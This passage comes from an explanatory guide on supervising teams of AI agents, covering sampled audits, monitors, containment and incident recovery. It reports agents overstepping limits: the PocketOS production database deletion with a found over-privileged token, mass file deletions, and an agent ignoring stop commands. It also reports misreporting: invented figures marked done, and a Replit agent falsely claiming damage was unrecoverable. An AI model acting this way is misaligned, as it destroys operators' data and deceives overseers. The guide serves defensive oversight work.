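2. While the agents work, a program counts the text each one receives and stops any agent that gets three blank pages in a row.
3. When the records arrive, a program tests all 1,000. It looks for each figure in the text the agent received and compares it with last year's.
4. A person opens five filings from each agent's batch, including the last one.
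5. The person opens at least five more for every agent that the monitor flagged.
6. The coordinator asks agents about specific discrepancies that remain.

The extra audit in step 5 is worthwhile because an alarm makes it much more likely that the agent has failed. In the example, an agent that says "done" but sets off the monitor has a 53% chance of having failed. Checking five records and finding them all correct lowers this to 3.4%, and checking ten lowers it to 0.1% if all are correct. The extra five take about 15 minutes to check.

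A good question in step 6 includes the conflicting evidence. For example, the coordinator could ask, "The file reader returned no text for filing 612, but your table gives revenue of 4,200. Where did that figure come from?" The agent could no longer plausibly reply "All is well", and if it names another source, the coordinator can open it.

How the coordinator presents the work to the person in step 4 may also affect how carefully that person reviews it. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) cites research in which managers were less likely to review a document carefully if they believed an "AI employee" had written it. The coordinator can hand over just the figures and the filings, without describing the agents as colleagues or passing on their covering notes.

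### High stakes, irreversible actions and work with no test

If a bank wanted to use the table to decide on loans, checking a sample might not be enough. The coordinator could have a second agent read every filing with a different file reader, and have a person open each filing where the two disagree. ASD recommends requiring approval from several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and from a person as well when the stakes are high. Models often make the same mistakes, so the person's check is most useful if they open the filing themselves instead of reviewing the agents' verdicts.

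Irreversible actions need a check beforehand, because an audit may come too late. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised. Nobody reviewing a daily list of alarms could have stopped that. Irreversible actions can also harm people outside the job. An August notice from ASD (2026) describes an AI assistant that, while booking gym classes for its user, removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo it.

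ASD's main advice is that the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. It also recommends giving each agent only the access its task requires. The filings agents need to read documents and write to one table, so they shouldn't be able to delete anything outside that table.

Work with no test, such as advice on which company to buy, loses the most powerful check in the calculation. The result would stop at 1.4%, and even that assumes a monitor would recognise 80% of bad advice, which seems unlikely. The coordinator can have an expert review the advice and, where possible, act on it in small steps, so that a mistake shows up before it does much damage.

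### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage their bookings. On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the company's main database in nine seconds, as founder Jer Crane recounted in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, was doing routine work in a test version of the system. When login details didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. To do this, it searched for an access token (a password for programs) and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave full access to the account. The volume turned out to hold the live database. Crane told Aquino he was watching from his computer when it happened, and then started getting texts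 because systems were going down.

Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test version, and that it hadn't verified this or read Railway's documentation. It also quoted a rule against running destructive commands that the user hadn't requested, and admitted to breaking every principle it had been given.

The reply helped a little with the diagnosis. A wrong guess about the test version is a plausible cause, and the action record would show whether the agent had opened the documentation. But the rules were in the agent's instructions, so it could list them afterwards whether or not they had influenced what it did. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to be skeptical of some of the details because they came from the chatbot. The reply also didn't mention that the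 token had excessive access or that Railway's system carried out the deletion immediately. Without those two conditions, the guess would have done far less damage.

The reply didn't help with the recovery. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began to rebuild the newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, which the agent had not touched. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company later recovered the database with all its data.

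Crane and Railway disagree about Railway's tokens and backups. Crane writes that the tokens can't be limited to certain tasks and that the backups sit in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, although Railway didn't make the choice obvious, and that Railway also keeps separate backups at another site. Each side had a reason to blame the other, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway has customers to reassure, but the recovery suggests that more had survived than Crane could see at the time.

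Two safeguards also failed together in this case. Cursor's general rules and PocketOS's project rules both prohibited this kind of action, but both relied on the agent to follow written instructions. A third set of rules would probably have added little. Railway has since added a safeguard that doesn't depend on the agent. It now delays deletions for 48 hours, during which a person can undo them.

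Others may have been less lucky. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work on a finished season.

### Pause the agent and save the records

Suppose the person auditing agent 7's batch opens the first filing and finds a revenue figure different from the agent's. The coordinator should pause agent 7 but not shut it down yet. Ending the process can erase the agent's context, which may be the best record of the information the agent was using.

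AI Investigations' *First Hours* (2026), a playbook for incidents with agents, recommends using the mildest measure that stops the harm. It starts with revoking the agent's access to other services, then disconnecting it from the network, then suspending it and, as a last resort, killing the process. The playbook is an unsigned first version with little testing in practice, but official advice from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre is similar. The Centre suggests disabling an agent's tools or making them read-only, replacing its credentials, and keeping these measures reversible.

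Telling the agent to stop is not enough. AI Investigations describes one that kept deleting despite repeated stop commands until its operator killed the process. The agent being stopped may also have started scheduled jobs or other agents that continue without it, so the coordinator has to look for those too.

Some of this can be automated. *AIR* (2026) presents a system that checks after each step whether the agent's last action has caused an incident. If it has, the agent follows preset instructions to stop the harm and repair the damage, then ends its original task. The system also derives a new rule to catch similar plans in the future. Because the agent that caused the problem also carries out the repair, the coordinator should verify the repair separately.

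The coordinator then saves the records before it questions the agent. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends keeping the model's raw outputs, because the same input may not produce the same output again, and collecting logs from the outside systems the agent used. It recommends making copies before containing the incident, whereas the Isle of Man's advice puts stopping the harm first. The coordinator can reconcile the two by revoking the agent's access first, since that leaves its context intact. Agent 7 does no further damage once it has delivered its table, so in that case the coordinator can safely copy first.

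Because some records disappear sooner than others, AI Investigations recommends saving the live session first, then the agent's files, and asking the model's provider to keep its logs, which it may otherwise delete within 30 days. The people involved should also write down what they remember before they talk to one another or read the agent's explanation.

Questioning the agent too early adds its explanation to the session and may influence how people remember events. The explanation can also mislead them about what to do next. AI Investigations describes an earlier incident in which an agent on the coding platform Replit falsely claimed that it was impossible to undo its damage. Anyone who believed it might have given up on recoverable data.

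Once the records are safe, the coordinator can question a copy of the saved session and leave the original unchanged. It could ask several copies the same question, worded differently for each. If the copies give different reasons for the invented figures, the coordinator shouldn't rely on any one of those reasons.

### Find what else is affected

Deleting agent 7's 100 records doesn't repair the work built on them. Agent 3 may have converted the figures into dollars, and another agent may have used the converted figures to calculate average profits by industry. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes blocking a bad event, repairing the item it affected, and repairing whatever came from that item. To claim a full recovery, the coordinator has to identify the later work, test whether the bad data still influences it, and state what it couldn't inspect.

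The links in the action record make this much easier, but only if the coordinator set them up before the job began. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) recommends planning for recovery when deploying a system. The software can then withdraw a tool or result that turns out to be bad and mark everything that depends on it as invalid, without restoring the whole system. In the filings job, that means recalculating agent 3's conversions and the industry averages, and keeping the other 900 original records.

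The coordinator then repairs the file reader and gives agent 7's filings to a fresh agent, without the old records or conversation. An agent that saw those might copy an invented figure or accept the earlier claim that the batch was complete. The coordinator can also give a second fresh agent a few filings and the unrepaired version of the reader. If that agent invents figures too, repairing the reader isn't enough, and the coordinator should also change the instructions or the model.

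The unreadable filing should become a permanent test. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in AI agents, recommends turning each incident into a test for later versions of the system.

The coordinator also has to widen the sample, because the fault may have affected other agents. It starts with the quick check, counting how much text each of the other nine received. Auditing ten more records from each takes four and a half hours. If all of those records are correct, the highest plausible error rate for each agent falls from about 45% to about 18% (at 95% confidence).

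### Decide whether to stop the team

Whether to stop the other agents depends on what the fault could still affect.

| What the coordinator finds | What to stop |
|---|---|
| Only agent 7's file reader is broken | Agent 7 |
| Other agents use the same reader or instructions | Every agent that uses them |
| Other agents have built on agent 7's figures | Those agents, until they have correct figures |
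| Harm is still spreading, or nobody knows the cause | The whole team |

Stopping all the agents does little harm in the filings job, because the documents will still be there tomorrow. It could do a lot of harm if the agents were running a hospital's appointment system. A coordinator in that position should decide in advance which work people can take over, and how.

Someone also needs the authority to act on a failed check. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* describes a team of agents responding to a security breach. The lead agent isolated the wrong machine, and an analyst agent identified the right one and objected. The lead replied that it couldn't authorise a change and told the analyst to note the conflict in its own record. The wrong decision stayed in the final records.

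CoSAI recommends naming an incident commander, who is accountable for the decision to take a model offline. For the filings team, the commander could be the person who requested the table. Any agent or auditor who finds a false record should be able to reach the commander without going through the agent that made the mistake.

Restarting should be gradual. The coordinator could give the fresh agent ten filings, check its work on all ten, and only then give it the other 90. CoSAI also recommends closer monitoring during recovery and a review within one to two weeks. That review should cover the checks as well as agent 7, since the coordinator needs to know why three blank pages in a row didn't stop the job.
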